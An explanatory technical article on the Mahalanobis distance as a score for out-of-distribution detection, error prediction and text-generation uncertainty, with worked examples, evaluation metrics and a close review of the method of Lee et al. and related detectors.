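# Mahalanobis distance as an out-of-distribution and uncertainty score, from classifiers to text generation

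## What the Mahalanobis distance measures and how such scores are judged

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the centre of a set of data, allowing for how much the data vary in each direction. The Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced it in 1936, prompted by the problem of using measurements to judge how similar skulls are. In 2018 Kimin Lee and colleagues applied it to neural image classifiers to detect inputs unlike the training data. Researchers have since used it to predict when a classifier is wrong and to score text generated by language models.

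A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers, one per layer. The list at a chosen layer is the input's feature vector, also called a hidden state or activation in language models. Similar inputs tend to have similar vectors, so a vector far from all the usual ones is a sign that the input is unusual. It is a less clear sign that the network's output is wrong. A photograph from a new make of camera may produce an odd vector and still get the right label, and the network may mislabel an ordinary photograph.

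### The formula and a two-point example

The calculation starts from a reference set: examples, usually from the training data, that stand for what is familiar. Their feature vectors have a mean μ, which is just the average vector, and a covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries record how strongly each pair of features rises and falls together. For a new feature vector z, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

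MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The formula multiplies the difference z − μ by itself, as in any squared distance, but with the inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ in between. This matrix gives differences along a direction less weight the more the reference data vary in that direction. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. MD here means the squared form, though many textbooks take the square root. Some papers put a minus sign in front so that a high score means a familiar input. When the reference data fall into classes, it is common to fit one mean per class and keep the smallest distance.

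Take two features with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Height and arm span, suitably rescaled, behave roughly like this, since tall people mostly have long arms. The point (1, 1) is then a fairly tall person with fairly long arms, and (1, −1) is an equally tall person with short ones. Both points lie √2 from the origin in ordinary distance. For this covariance matrix the formula works out as

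MD(a, b) = (a² − 1.6ab + b²) / 0.36

which gives 0.4 / 0.36 = 1.11 for (1, 1) and 3.6 / 0.36 = 10 for (1, −1). The reason is easy to see along the diagonals. The data have a variance of 1.8 in the direction where both features rise together and only 0.2 in the direction where one rises as the other falls. Each point has an ordinary squared distance of 2, and dividing 2 by those two variances gives the same 1.11 and 10.

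### Distance as a Gaussian log-density

The formula has a second reading. A Gaussian (normal) distribution in d dimensions with mean μ and covariance Σ has a probability density p(z) whose negative logarithm is

−log p(z) = ½ MD(z) + ½ d log(2π) + ½ log|Σ|

where |Σ| is the determinant of the covariance matrix. The last two terms do not depend on z. For one fitted Gaussian, then, ranking inputs by distance is the same as ranking them from most to least probable. In the example, the density at (1, 1) is e^((10 − 1.11)/2), or about 85 times, the density at (1, −1). The equivalence breaks down between Gaussians with different covariances, because log|Σ| then differs too.

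Li (2022), in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, used this link to look for anomalies inside language models. Li fitted a Gaussian to the activations of RoBERTa, a transformer model of English, on 1,000 ordinary sentences, then tested it on pairs of sentences that differ in one small respect, one acceptable English and the other not. The unacceptable sentence got the higher total negative log-density in 83.0% of pairs. When Li kept only the variances and dropped the correlations between features, the figure fell to 75.5%, so the off-diagonal entries of Σ helped distinguish the sentences. Errors of grammar raised the score from fairly early layers and errors of meaning from later ones, but sentences that only violated common sense did not raise it at any layer.

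The distance formula doesn't require Gaussian data, but if z does come from the Gaussian, we can predict how MD will be distributed. A change of coordinates turns MD into the sum of the squares of d independent standard normal variables, which has a chi-square distribution with mean d and standard deviation √(2d). In two dimensions the mean is 2, and a value above 10 turns up about once in 150 draws. Li's vectors had 768 entries, so the mean is 768 and the standard deviation is about 39. A familiar input should therefore score near 768, and practically never near zero. A score of 800 would be unremarkable, while 1,000 would be almost six standard deviations above the mean. Because the mean depends on d, raw distances from layers of different sizes are not comparable. These figures assume that the vectors are Gaussian and that we know their true mean and covariance, and Li cites earlier findings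 that embeddings are sometimes not Gaussian.

### Three uses of one number

Researchers use the distance for three tasks. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means telling whether an input comes from a different source than the reference data. Error prediction means telling whether the model's answer is wrong. Selective generation means showing a generated text only when its estimated quality is high enough, which requires a score that ranks texts by quality. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark around selective generation, with question answering, translation and summarization tasks.

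Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, stated the first two as separate problems. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and tested it on 10,000 held-out photographs from the same collection. It mislabelled 4.96% of them, nearly 500 images. On those mistakes its maximum softmax probability, the probability a classifier gives its top class, averaged 80%. Because the data had not shifted between training and testing, a perfect OOD detector would have accepted all the mislabelled images.

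Machine translation provides the opposite case. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, trained English–French systems on policy documents, news and web text, and used medical summaries as one of their OOD test sets. A single system scored 45.4 on news and 51.3 on the medical text in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. BLEU scores on different test sets are not strictly comparable because some text is easier to translate, but unfamiliar text can be the easier kind. A filter that withheld every medical sentence would have discarded translations that were, on average, at least as good as the ones it kept.

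How likely an unfamiliar input is to cause an error depends a good deal on how it is unfamiliar. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, distinguish covariate shift, where the input changes but its correct label does not (a cartoon of a cat is still a cat), from semantic shift, where the input belongs to none of the model's classes (an aeroplane given to a cat-or-dog classifier). Under semantic shift every answer is wrong, so detecting unfamiliar inputs also detects errors. Under covariate shift, most of the inputs detected may be ones the model labels correctly. Researchers divide semantic shift into near-OOD inputs, which resemble the familiar data, and far-OOD inputs, which plainly differ from it.

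For years, separate groups of researchers studied these tasks with separate tests. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger and colleagues (2022) ran what they describe as the first benchmark to compare the leading scores from each group. According to *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026), evaluations still mostly treat familiar and unfamiliar inputs separately. This separation matters because a good result on one task is weak evidence about another. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned for OOD detection did less well at detecting a model's own failures.

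### Lack of data and ambiguity in the data

A common explanation for the mismatch divides uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more data of the right kind would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data, and more data cannot remove it. For example, a scrawled digit that could be a 1 or a 7 remains ambiguous however many digits a network has trained on.

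On this account, distance stands in for epistemic uncertainty. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) argue in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* that a new sort of input lies far from the training data, but the distance shrinks once such inputs are added to that data, as epistemic uncertainty should. For aleatoric uncertainty they use softmax entropy, which is high when a classifier spreads its probability over several classes. They trained networks on growing portions of a digit collection to which they had added ambiguous digits. With more data, the density of the test digits' feature vectors rose, while softmax entropy stayed about level. They also found that the densities of clear and ambiguous digits overlapped. An ambiguous digit can lie at an ordinary distance from the reference data and still get the wrong label.

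The result depended on training that limited how far the network's feature space could stretch or compress differences between inputs. Two older designs without that constraint placed pictures of clothing among the digits in feature space, and density no longer separated them.

Other researchers doubt that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be relied on this heavily. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that papers have defined epistemic uncertainty through density, information gain and variance, which are different quantities. They also dispute the assumptions that a model's uncertainty must grow with distance from the training data and that it tracks accuracy. Li and colleagues note that if epistemic uncertainty means uncertainty about the model's parameters, it vanishes as the amount of familiar data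 grows without limit, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In a small experiment with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, their epistemic score became worse at OOD detection as the training set grew.

Distance can still be useful despite these objections, but whether a particular distance predicts errors has to be measured, not inferred from the label "epistemic."

### AUROC, FPR95 and PRR

The usual measure for OOD detection is AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. Hendrycks and Gimpel explain it more simply as the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three familiar inputs have distances 1, 2 and 5, and two unfamiliar inputs have distances 4 and 9. Pairing each unfamiliar input with each familiar one gives six pairs. The unfamiliar input has the larger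 distance in five of them (the exception is 4 against 5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used Mahalanobis distance to detect photographs of dogs, which it was certain to mislabel. The AUROC was 0.537, hardly better than chance.

AUROC does not account for how rare the positive cases are. When Hendrycks and Gimpel used maximum softmax probability to detect a classifier's errors on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.93. But the area under the precision–recall curve, which falls when many of the flagged cases are false alarms, was only 0.43 with errors as the positive class, against about 0.05 for a random score.

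FPR95 measures performance at a single threshold, the one that lets 95% of familiar inputs pass. It is the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass, so lower is better. If 60 out of 100 unfamiliar images pass, FPR95 is 60%. The name makes sense only if familiar inputs are the positive class, as they are in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026), because an unfamiliar input that passes is then a false positive.

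AUROC and FPR95 can disagree sharply. Suppose that, of 100 familiar inputs, 90 are at distance 1 and 10 unusual ones are at distance 10, while all the unfamiliar inputs are at distance 5. The AUROC is 0.9. But accepting 95% of the familiar inputs requires a threshold of 10, which also accepts every unfamiliar input, so FPR95 is 100%.

Generated text brings a further difficulty, because a translation or a summary is rarely just right or wrong. AUROC needs a cut-off on quality to divide good outputs from bad, and Vashurin and colleagues complain that researchers have chosen it rather arbitrarily, which makes results hard to compare. They prefer the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). It comes from rejecting the most uncertain outputs one after another and tracking the average quality of those that remain:

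PRR = (area for the score − area for random rejection) / (area for perfect rejection − area for random rejection)

Suppose a model gives four answers, two right (quality 1) and two wrong (quality 0). Rejecting the answers with the highest uncertainty scores first removes a wrong answer, then a right one, then the other wrong one. The average quality of the remaining answers is as follows.

| Answers rejected | Perfect order | Order by the score | Random order, on average |
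|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Sum | 3.17 | 2.67 | 2.00 |

With the sums used in place of areas, PRR is 0.67 / 1.17, or 0.57. PRR is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for a random one. A negative value means that rejecting answers by score tends to remove the better ones first, which Malinin and Gales call "perverse".

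Published PRR values depend on the maximum share of outputs rejected. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses rejection rates from 0 to 100%, while *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Uncertainty Quantification of AI Agents* (2026) stops at 50%, on the grounds that nobody would discard more than half of an agent's work. In the small example, stopping at two rejections lowers the PRR from 0.57 to 0.25, although the order is unchanged. PRR values from papers with different conventions are therefore not directly comparable.

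The kind of question also affects a score's PRR. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compares matched versions of 539 questions, with rejection capped at 75%. For questions with a single right answer, sequence probability (the probability a model gives the whole text it generated) had an average PRR of 0.580 across five language models. For versions with several acceptable answers, such as naming one of the two main factions in the English Civil War, the average fell to 0.417. A model that could give either answer divides its probability between them, which lowers the sequence probability even though both are correct. The study did not test distances between activations.

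Vashurin and colleagues describe scores of this family as good at spotting OOD inputs, but found that most of them did poorly at ranking generated text. They pooled outputs from all their tasks and two open models, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B, and sorted them into seven bands by length. Mahalanobis distance had a PRR of 0.12 for outputs of one or two characters and a negative PRR in the other six bands, down to −0.48. The PRR of sequence probability ranged from 0.71 for the shortest outputs to 0.26 for the longest. Pooling may explain some of the gap, since a score can misorder whole datasets as well as single answers, but most distance and density scores also did poorly on individual question-answering tasks.

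## Fitting the score to a trained classifier

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, started from image classifiers that were already trained and left their weights alone. Fitting the score takes one pass over the training images and some averaging:

1. Run each training image through the network and record its feature vector z at the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores.
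2. Average the vectors of each class c to get the class mean μ_c.
3. Subtract from every vector the mean of its own class. The average of (z − μ_c)(z − μ_c)ᵀ over all training images, whatever their class, is the covariance matrix Σ.
4. For a new image, compute the distance to every class mean and keep the smallest:

score(z) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Lee and colleagues use the version with a minus sign in front. Their main network was a 34-layer ResNet, a common design for image recognition, with 512 features at the penultimate layer.

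Step 3 produces a tied covariance, a single matrix that all the classes share while each keeps its own mean. It differs from the covariance of the whole training set, which also includes the spread between the class means. CIFAR-100, a collection like CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes, has only 500 training images per class. A covariance matrix computed from 500 vectors of 512 numbers has no inverse, so the distance could not be computed with a separate matrix for each class. Pooling the classes provides 50,000 vectors for one matrix, but the method then has to treat every class as if it spread out in the same way.

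### Three classes in two dimensions

Suppose a network has two features and three classes, with two training examples in each.

| Class | Training vectors | Mean | Differences from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) and (4, 2) | (2, 1) | ±(2, 1) |
| B | (6, 2) and (10, 4) | (8, 3) | ±(2, 1) |
| C | (2, 6) and (4, 10) | (3, 8) | ±(1, 2) |

Averaging over the six differences gives a variance of 18/6 = 3 for the first feature, 12/6 = 2 for the second, and a covariance of 12/6 = 2 between them. After inverting this matrix, the squared distance for a difference of (a, b) from a class mean is

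MD(a, b) = a² − 2ab + 1.5b²

A new image has the feature vector (5, 4). It differs from the mean of A by (3, 3), from B by (−3, 1) and from C by (2, −4), which gives squared Mahalanobis distances of 4.5, 16.5 and 44. The nearest class is A, and the score is 4.5. The squared Euclidean distances are 18, 10 and 20, so B would be nearest by that measure. A is nearest by Mahalanobis distance because the training data vary mostly along the direction in which both features rise together, and the new point lies in that direction from A.

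Another image has the vector (2, 4), directly above the mean of A. Its ordinary squared distance to that mean is only 9, but its score is 13.5, three times that of the first image. The score is higher because few training examples vary in the second feature without varying in the first.

The example also shows that tying the covariance makes members of a class with an unusual shape look more atypical than they are. The training vectors of A and B lie at a distance of 1.5 from their own means, and those of C at 3, because C spreads in a different direction and supplies only a third of the data. The average over all six vectors is 2, the number of features, as it always is when a tied fit is scored on its own training data.

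Since the fit consists of averages, adding a class later takes little computation. One computes the new class's mean and updates the shared covariance matrix with its covariance. Lee and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-100, starting with half the classes and adding the rest one by one. They measured the area under the curve of accuracy on old classes against accuracy on new ones. The distance classifier reached 40.0%, and a softmax classifier whose last layer they retrained at each step reached 32.7%.

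### From Gaussian classes to a softmax classifier

The theoretical case for the method rests on a link with the softmax, the function that turns a classifier's class scores into probabilities. For each class the last layer computes a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The softmax exponentiates these scores and divides each by their total:

P(c | z) = exp(w_cᵀz + b_c) / (sum over all classes k of exp(w_kᵀz + b_k))

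Now suppose that the feature vectors of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ_c and the shared covariance Σ, and that class c makes up a share π_c of the data. By Bayes' rule, P(c | z) is proportional to π_c times the density of class c at z. The constant in front of a Gaussian density depends only on Σ, so it is the same for every class and cancels. What is left is π_c exp(−½ MD_c(z)), where MD_c is the distance to the mean of class c. Multiplying out the distance gives

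MD_c(z) = zᵀΣ⁻¹z − 2μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹z + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

The term zᵀΣ⁻¹z does not depend on the class either, and it cancels too. The rest is linear in z, and it is exactly a softmax classifier with

w_c = Σ⁻¹μ_c and b_c = −½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + log π_c

If each class had its own covariance, the quadratic term would differ between classes and would not cancel, so the classifier would no longer be linear.

In the worked example, with equally common classes, the weights for A are (1, −0.5) and the constant is −0.75, leaving out log π_c because it is the same for every class. The vector (5, 4) gets class scores of 2.25, −3.75 and −17.5, so the softmax gives A a probability of 99.8%. A's score is 6 higher than B's, half the difference between their distances (4.5 for A and 16.5 for B), which matches the derivation.

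The cancelled term matters for detection because, without it, the probabilities depend only on the differences between the distances, not on how large the distances are. A third vector, (20, 0), is far from all the training data. Its distances are 361.5 to A, 229.5 to B and 657 to C. B is the closest by 132, so its softmax probability is 1 to more than twenty decimal places, even though the Mahalanobis score of 229.5 is enormous for a two-feature network. Lee and colleagues prefer distances because a softmax can assign very high confidence to an abnormal input if the input lies far from the boundary between classes.

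### Why softmax does not imply Gaussian features

So Gaussian classes with a tied covariance yield a softmax classifier. Lee and colleagues suggest that the features of a trained softmax classifier "might also follow" such Gaussians. They are right to be cautious, because the first claim does not imply the second.

Stanford's *cs229 ml notes* (2021) give a counterexample with Poisson distributions, which describe counts. Suppose that a single feature counts something, with a mean of 2 in one class and 6 in the other, and that the classes are equally common. The Poisson probability of a count x is λˣe^(−λ)/x!, where λ is the mean. In the ratio between the classes x! cancels and leaves 3ˣe^(−4), so the log-odds are

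log(P(class 2 | x) / P(class 1 | x)) = 1.10x − 4

This is linear in x, so a softmax classifier is exactly right for these data. It gives the second class a probability of 33% at a count of 3 and 60% at a count of 4. But the feature is not Gaussian, since counts are non-negative whole numbers. The covariance is not tied either, because the variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, which is 2 in one class and 6 in the other.

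The same cancellation works for a large group of distributions. Lakkapragada (2026), in *Exponential Family Discriminant Analysis*, writes the density of each class as

p(x | c) = h(x) exp(η_c · T(x) − A(η_c))

where h and T are the same for all classes and only the parameter η_c varies. In any comparison between classes h(x) drops out, and the log-odds are linear in T(x). Whenever T(x) is simply x, the result is a softmax classifier. The function h is 1/x! for the Poisson and exp(−½ xᵀΣ⁻¹x) for Gaussians with a tied covariance. *Inference with Discriminative Posterior* (2008) quotes a theorem for equally common classes: the log-odds are linear in this way if and only if the class distributions all belong to one such family.

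This gap is serious for OOD detection. Training a softmax classifier constrains P(c | z), the probability of each class given the features, but does not determine p(z), how common those features are. Multiplying any softmax classifier's P(c | z) by almost any p(z) gives class distributions consistent with both. The distance score estimates how rare z is within the nearest class, so it depends most on the part of the Gaussian assumption that softmax training does not determine.

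Lee and colleagues also offered experimental support. They assigned test images to the nearest class mean and got about the same accuracy as the softmax on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. This is good evidence that the means and the shared matrix separate the classes, but much weaker evidence that the features are Gaussian, because a badly wrong density can leave accuracy almost unchanged. In Lakkapragada's simulations with data from exponential distributions, which are heavily skewed, the Gaussian model with tied covariance classified 68.9% of cases correctly, against 69.2% for a model with the right distribution. But its probabilities were off by 5.8 percentage points on average, compared with 2.4 for the right model.

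Later papers checked the derivation's assumptions directly. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that the features of several strong image models have much heavier tails than Gaussians would, though one model's features came close to Gaussian. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2020) calls the tied covariance "implausible" and traces the score's success to directions in feature space that matter little for classification. The derivation is best read as motivation for the score, whose value has to be shown by experiment.

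### ODIN and the input perturbation

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced ODIN, the leading detector in 2018, in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. ODIN uses the softmax with two modifications. One is temperature scaling, which divides all the class scores by a number T before the softmax. Training uses T = 1, and ODIN often uses T = 1,000. Two invented images show why this can help.

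| Image | Class scores (dog, cat, truck) | Top probability at T = 1 | Top probability at T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar dog | 10, 9, 0 | 0.731 | 0.3346 |
| Unfamiliar object | 6, 3, 3 | 0.909 | 0.3340 |

At T = 1 the familiar dog looks less certain than the unfamiliar object, only because dogs resemble cats. At a high temperature the ranking depends almost entirely on how far the top score lies above the average of the others, which is 5.5 for the dog and 3 for the object. Liang and colleagues observed that in real networks, too, familiar images tend to have a top score further above the rest, and runner-up classes whose scores differ more from one another. A high temperature also brings all the probabilities close to one divided by the number of classes. They still rank images, but *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points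 out that they may no longer be meaningful as measures of confidence.

ODIN's other modification shifts every pixel value in the image by a small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the top softmax probability. This is the reverse of an adversarial attack, which shifts pixels to make the classifier fail. The log-probability rises by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute gradients, the rates at which it changes with each pixel. Liang and colleagues found that, among images with the same softmax score, these gradients tend to be larger for familiar images, so their probabilities rise more. With both changes, a network trained on CIFAR-10 accepted 4.3% of images from one OOD collection at the FPR95 threshold, down from 34.7% with the unmodified maximum softmax probability.

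Lee and colleagues adapted the pixel shift to their own score. They find the nearest class, move each pixel so as to reduce the distance to its mean, and then measure the distance again:

x̂ = x − ε sign(∇ₓ MD(x))

Here ∇ₓ MD(x) is the gradient of the distance with respect to the pixels. It isn't obvious that a step to reduce the distance should help. If the two features in the worked example were themselves the pixels, a step of 0.1 would lower the score of (5, 4) from 4.5 to 4.2 and that of (2, 4) from 13.5 to 12.0. The more distant point's score would fall more, narrowing the gap between the two, because the slope of a squared distance grows with the distance. Any benefit must come from how strongly the network's features respond to changes in the pixels. Lee and colleagues report the benefit as an experimental finding.

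### The weighted sum over layers

Their other addition is to fit means and a covariance at the end of every block of layers, not just at the penultimate layer. A convolutional layer produces a grid of values for each channel, and they average each grid to get one number per channel. The final score is a weighted sum, α₁M₁ + α₂M₂ + …, where M_ℓ is the score at layer ℓ and α_ℓ is its weight.

Earlier layers respond to simpler properties, such as edges and textures, which later layers may discard if classification does not need them. In a DenseNet (another common image network) trained on CIFAR-10, scores from earlier layers often separated OOD images better than scores from the last one. The best layer depends on the OOD images, so Lee and colleagues learned the weights by logistic regression, a simple classifier trained here to tell familiar from unfamiliar images by their layer scores. Layers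 that do not help get a weight near zero.

The additions also make the method slower. The algorithm perturbs the image separately for each layer, so each layer needs its own gradient and another run through the network up to that layer.

The effect of each part is clearest for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN house numbers as the OOD images. AUROC is in percent. The FPR95 column is 100 minus the share of house numbers that each method rejected.

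| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 89.88 | 67.53 |
| ODIN | 96.65 | 13.45 |
| Mahalanobis distance, penultimate layer only | 93.92 | 45.49 |
| … with input perturbation | 98.30 | 7.74 |
| … with the weighted layer sum | 98.37 | 8.55 |
| … with both | 99.14 | 3.58 |

The plain distance did better than maximum softmax probability but clearly worse than ODIN, and at the 95% threshold it still accepted almost half of the house numbers. Either addition alone made it better than ODIN. Their gains overlapped heavily, because each alone raised the AUROC by more than 4 points but both together raised it by only 5.2.

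### Tuning on the images to be detected

The plain distance has nothing to tune, but the additions need a perturbation size and a weight for each layer. Lee and colleagues set these in a way that may have inflated the results above. For each pairing of a familiar and an OOD collection, they held out 1,000 images from each for validation, tried eleven perturbation sizes, and trained the logistic regression to separate the two kinds of image. The detector tested on house numbers had therefore already been trained on other house numbers, whereas a detector in use has to handle inputs that nobody collected in advance.

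ODIN had the same advantage. Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images from each OOD collection and searched over ten temperatures and 21 perturbation sizes, although they report that the choice of OOD images for tuning made little difference. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) observes that this procedure produces one perturbation size for each OOD collection in the benchmark. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of OOD detectors, lists both methods among those tuned on test samples and warns that this leads to overoptimistic results. Its own protocol tunes on OOD images from categories that do not appear in the test.

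Lee and colleagues recognised the problem and ran a second set of experiments with adversarial images instead of OOD images. They made these by altering familiar images with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the classifier's error. TinyImageNet contains photographs of objects in 200 classes, and LSUN contains photographs of scenes. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC changed as follows:

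| OOD images | Maximum softmax probability | ODIN, tuned on OOD images | Full Mahalanobis score, tuned on OOD images | ODIN, tuned on adversarial images | Full Mahalanobis score, tuned on adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 79.5 | 93.9 | 98.4 | 72.0 | 84.4 |
| TinyImageNet | 77.2 | 87.6 | 98.2 | 83.6 | 87.9 |
| LSUN | 75.8 | 85.6 | 98.2 | 81.9 | 82.3 |

The score against SVHN fell from 98.4 to 84.4, and the share of SVHN images accepted as in-distribution at the 95% threshold rose from 8.1% to 58.1%. Lee and colleagues conclude that their method maintains its performance when tuned without OOD images, and that it then beats ODIN tuned with them. For this network, however, performance fell on all three collections, and the method did not beat ODIN tuned with OOD images on SVHN or LSUN. It still beat ODIN when both were tuned without OOD images.

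The loss was uneven. Classifiers trained on SVHN lost at most 1.7 points of AUROC, and a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 lost only 0.1 points when LSUN was the OOD set. Adversarial images seem to be a good substitute for some unfamiliar images and a poor one for others, and a user without OOD examples cannot tell which case applies.

The CIFAR-10 ResNet results give a rough estimate of how much of the additions' benefit comes from tuning on OOD images. Against SVHN, the untuned plain distance had an AUROC of 93.9, and the full method had 95.5 when tuned on adversarial images and 99.1 when tuned on SVHN images. About 70% of the gain in AUROC thus depended on tuning on SVHN. At the 95% threshold, the three versions accepted 45%, 24% and 4% of SVHN images, so about half of that improvement depended on tuning on SVHN.

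### Adversarial images

Lee and colleagues also used their score to detect adversarial images. They compared it with local intrinsic dimensionality, then the leading measure, which uses the distances from an image to its nearest neighbours in feature space. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the AUROC for images made with the Carlini–Wagner attack, one of the strongest at the time, was 95.8 for the Mahalanobis score and 82.2 for local intrinsic dimensionality. When they trained the detectors only on images from the simpler fast gradient sign attack, the figures were 93.9 and 77.5. These attacks were designed to fool the classifier, without accounting for the detector. Such results have not been a reliable sign of robustness, since attackers can bypass earlier detectors built on feature statistics relatively easily, as Kamoi and Kobayashi note.

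### What remains of the recipe

Current work keeps the basic score and has mostly dropped the additions to it. Müller and Hein report that researchers have moved to using only the penultimate layer, and describe the method as having no settings to tune. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) also defines the score as the distance to the nearest class mean under a shared covariance, with no perturbation or layer weights. Standards for tuning have changed as well. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) compares the distance with newer detectors and uses no OOD image to fit or select any of them.

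The plain version has done well under these stricter conditions, at least with some networks. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that the plain and relative versions are the best methods in the OpenOOD benchmarks for features from vision transformers, a newer type of image network.

The sum over layers has a more mixed record. When Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on CIFAR-10 with near-OOD images, the plain distance had an AUROC of 84.20 and the layered one only 60.43. But when Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) compared 24 detectors on microscope images, surgical video and brain scans in *OpenMIBOOD*, the layered version did best overall. This was largely because it detected covariate shifts, such as a different scanner or smoke in front of a surgical instrument. The diagnosis may still be correct in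 such cases, but Gutbrod and colleagues think these shifts are worth flagging in medicine, where training data are scarce and a classifier may not cope with a new scanner. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026), which also looks for a good way to combine layers, advises interpreting the layered score's results on this benchmark with caution.

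## Why similar but new inputs are missed, and the relative distance

The Mahalanobis distance detects some unfamiliar images far better than others. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet that Lee and colleagues used, the plain distance had an AUROC of 93.9 against photographs of house numbers. In later studies of networks trained on CIFAR-100, its AUROC against CIFAR-10 images was 74.9 for one network and 54.6 for another. The two datasets share no classes, so those networks mislabel every CIFAR-10 image, but the images look much like the training data. Splitting the distance into one term per direction of feature space helps show why it misses such inputs.

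### One term per direction

The eigenvectors of a covariance matrix are perpendicular directions along which the reference data are uncorrelated. There are as many of them as there are features, and the eigenvalue λᵢ of each is the variance of the data along it. If yᵢ is the coordinate of z − μ along the i-th eigenvector, then

MD(z) = y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + … + y_d²/λ_d

In the height and arm span example, the eigenvectors point along the two diagonals, and the eigenvalues, 1.8 and 0.2, are the variances in those directions.

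Each term in the squared Mahalanobis distance is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean along one principal direction. Over the data used for the fit, each term averages exactly 1, however small the variance in that direction. A direction with a millionth of the total variance adds as much to a familiar image's squared distance, on average, as the direction with the most variance. In ordinary squared distance, each direction contributes on average in proportion to its variance, so the few directions with the most variance account for most of the total.

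Dividing by the variance also has a drawback, because a change along a high-variance direction has to be large to raise the distance much. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) suggests this may be why detectors miss some oddly coloured artefacts in images. If colour varies a lot in the reference data, an unusual colour is only a few standard deviations from the mean.

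### House numbers and the low-variance directions

Kamoi and Kobayashi used the decomposition to find out which directions detect house numbers. They took a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with 512 features, and sorted the eigenvectors from highest to lowest variance. The first nine explained about 70% of the variance, but they supply only nine of the 512 units in a familiar image's average distance. Kamoi and Kobayashi then computed partial distances, which add up only some of the terms. They also tried a label-free distance, which fits a single Gaussian to all the training images and measures from the overall mean. The AUROC values were:

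| Directions used | Distance to the nearest class mean | Label-free distance |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 93.92 | 93.92 |
| First 9 | 88.09 | not reported |
| 10 to 512 | 94.05 | 93.94 |

The low-variance directions alone did as well as the full distance. The first nine directions did slightly worse than ordinary Euclidean distance, which scored 89.33. Ignoring the class labels made no difference.

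The same low-variance directions are nearly useless for classification. A logistic regression on the first nine directions of the label-free covariance classified 94.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, the same as with all 512. With only the other 503, accuracy was 20.5%, compared with 10% for guessing. Kamoi and Kobayashi call the choice of nine arbitrary, but nine were probably enough because ten class means span at most nine dimensions.

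They conclude that the distance uses information that the classifier hardly uses, whereas ODIN uses the class scores. If so, combining the two should help, and in most of their tests it did. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, with detectors tuned on house numbers and tested on TinyImageNet, the combination had an AUROC of 86.3, compared with 74.1 for the label-free distance alone and 68.2 for ODIN alone. For a ResNet in the same test, however, adding ODIN to the distance lowered the AUROC from 85.1 to 70.0.

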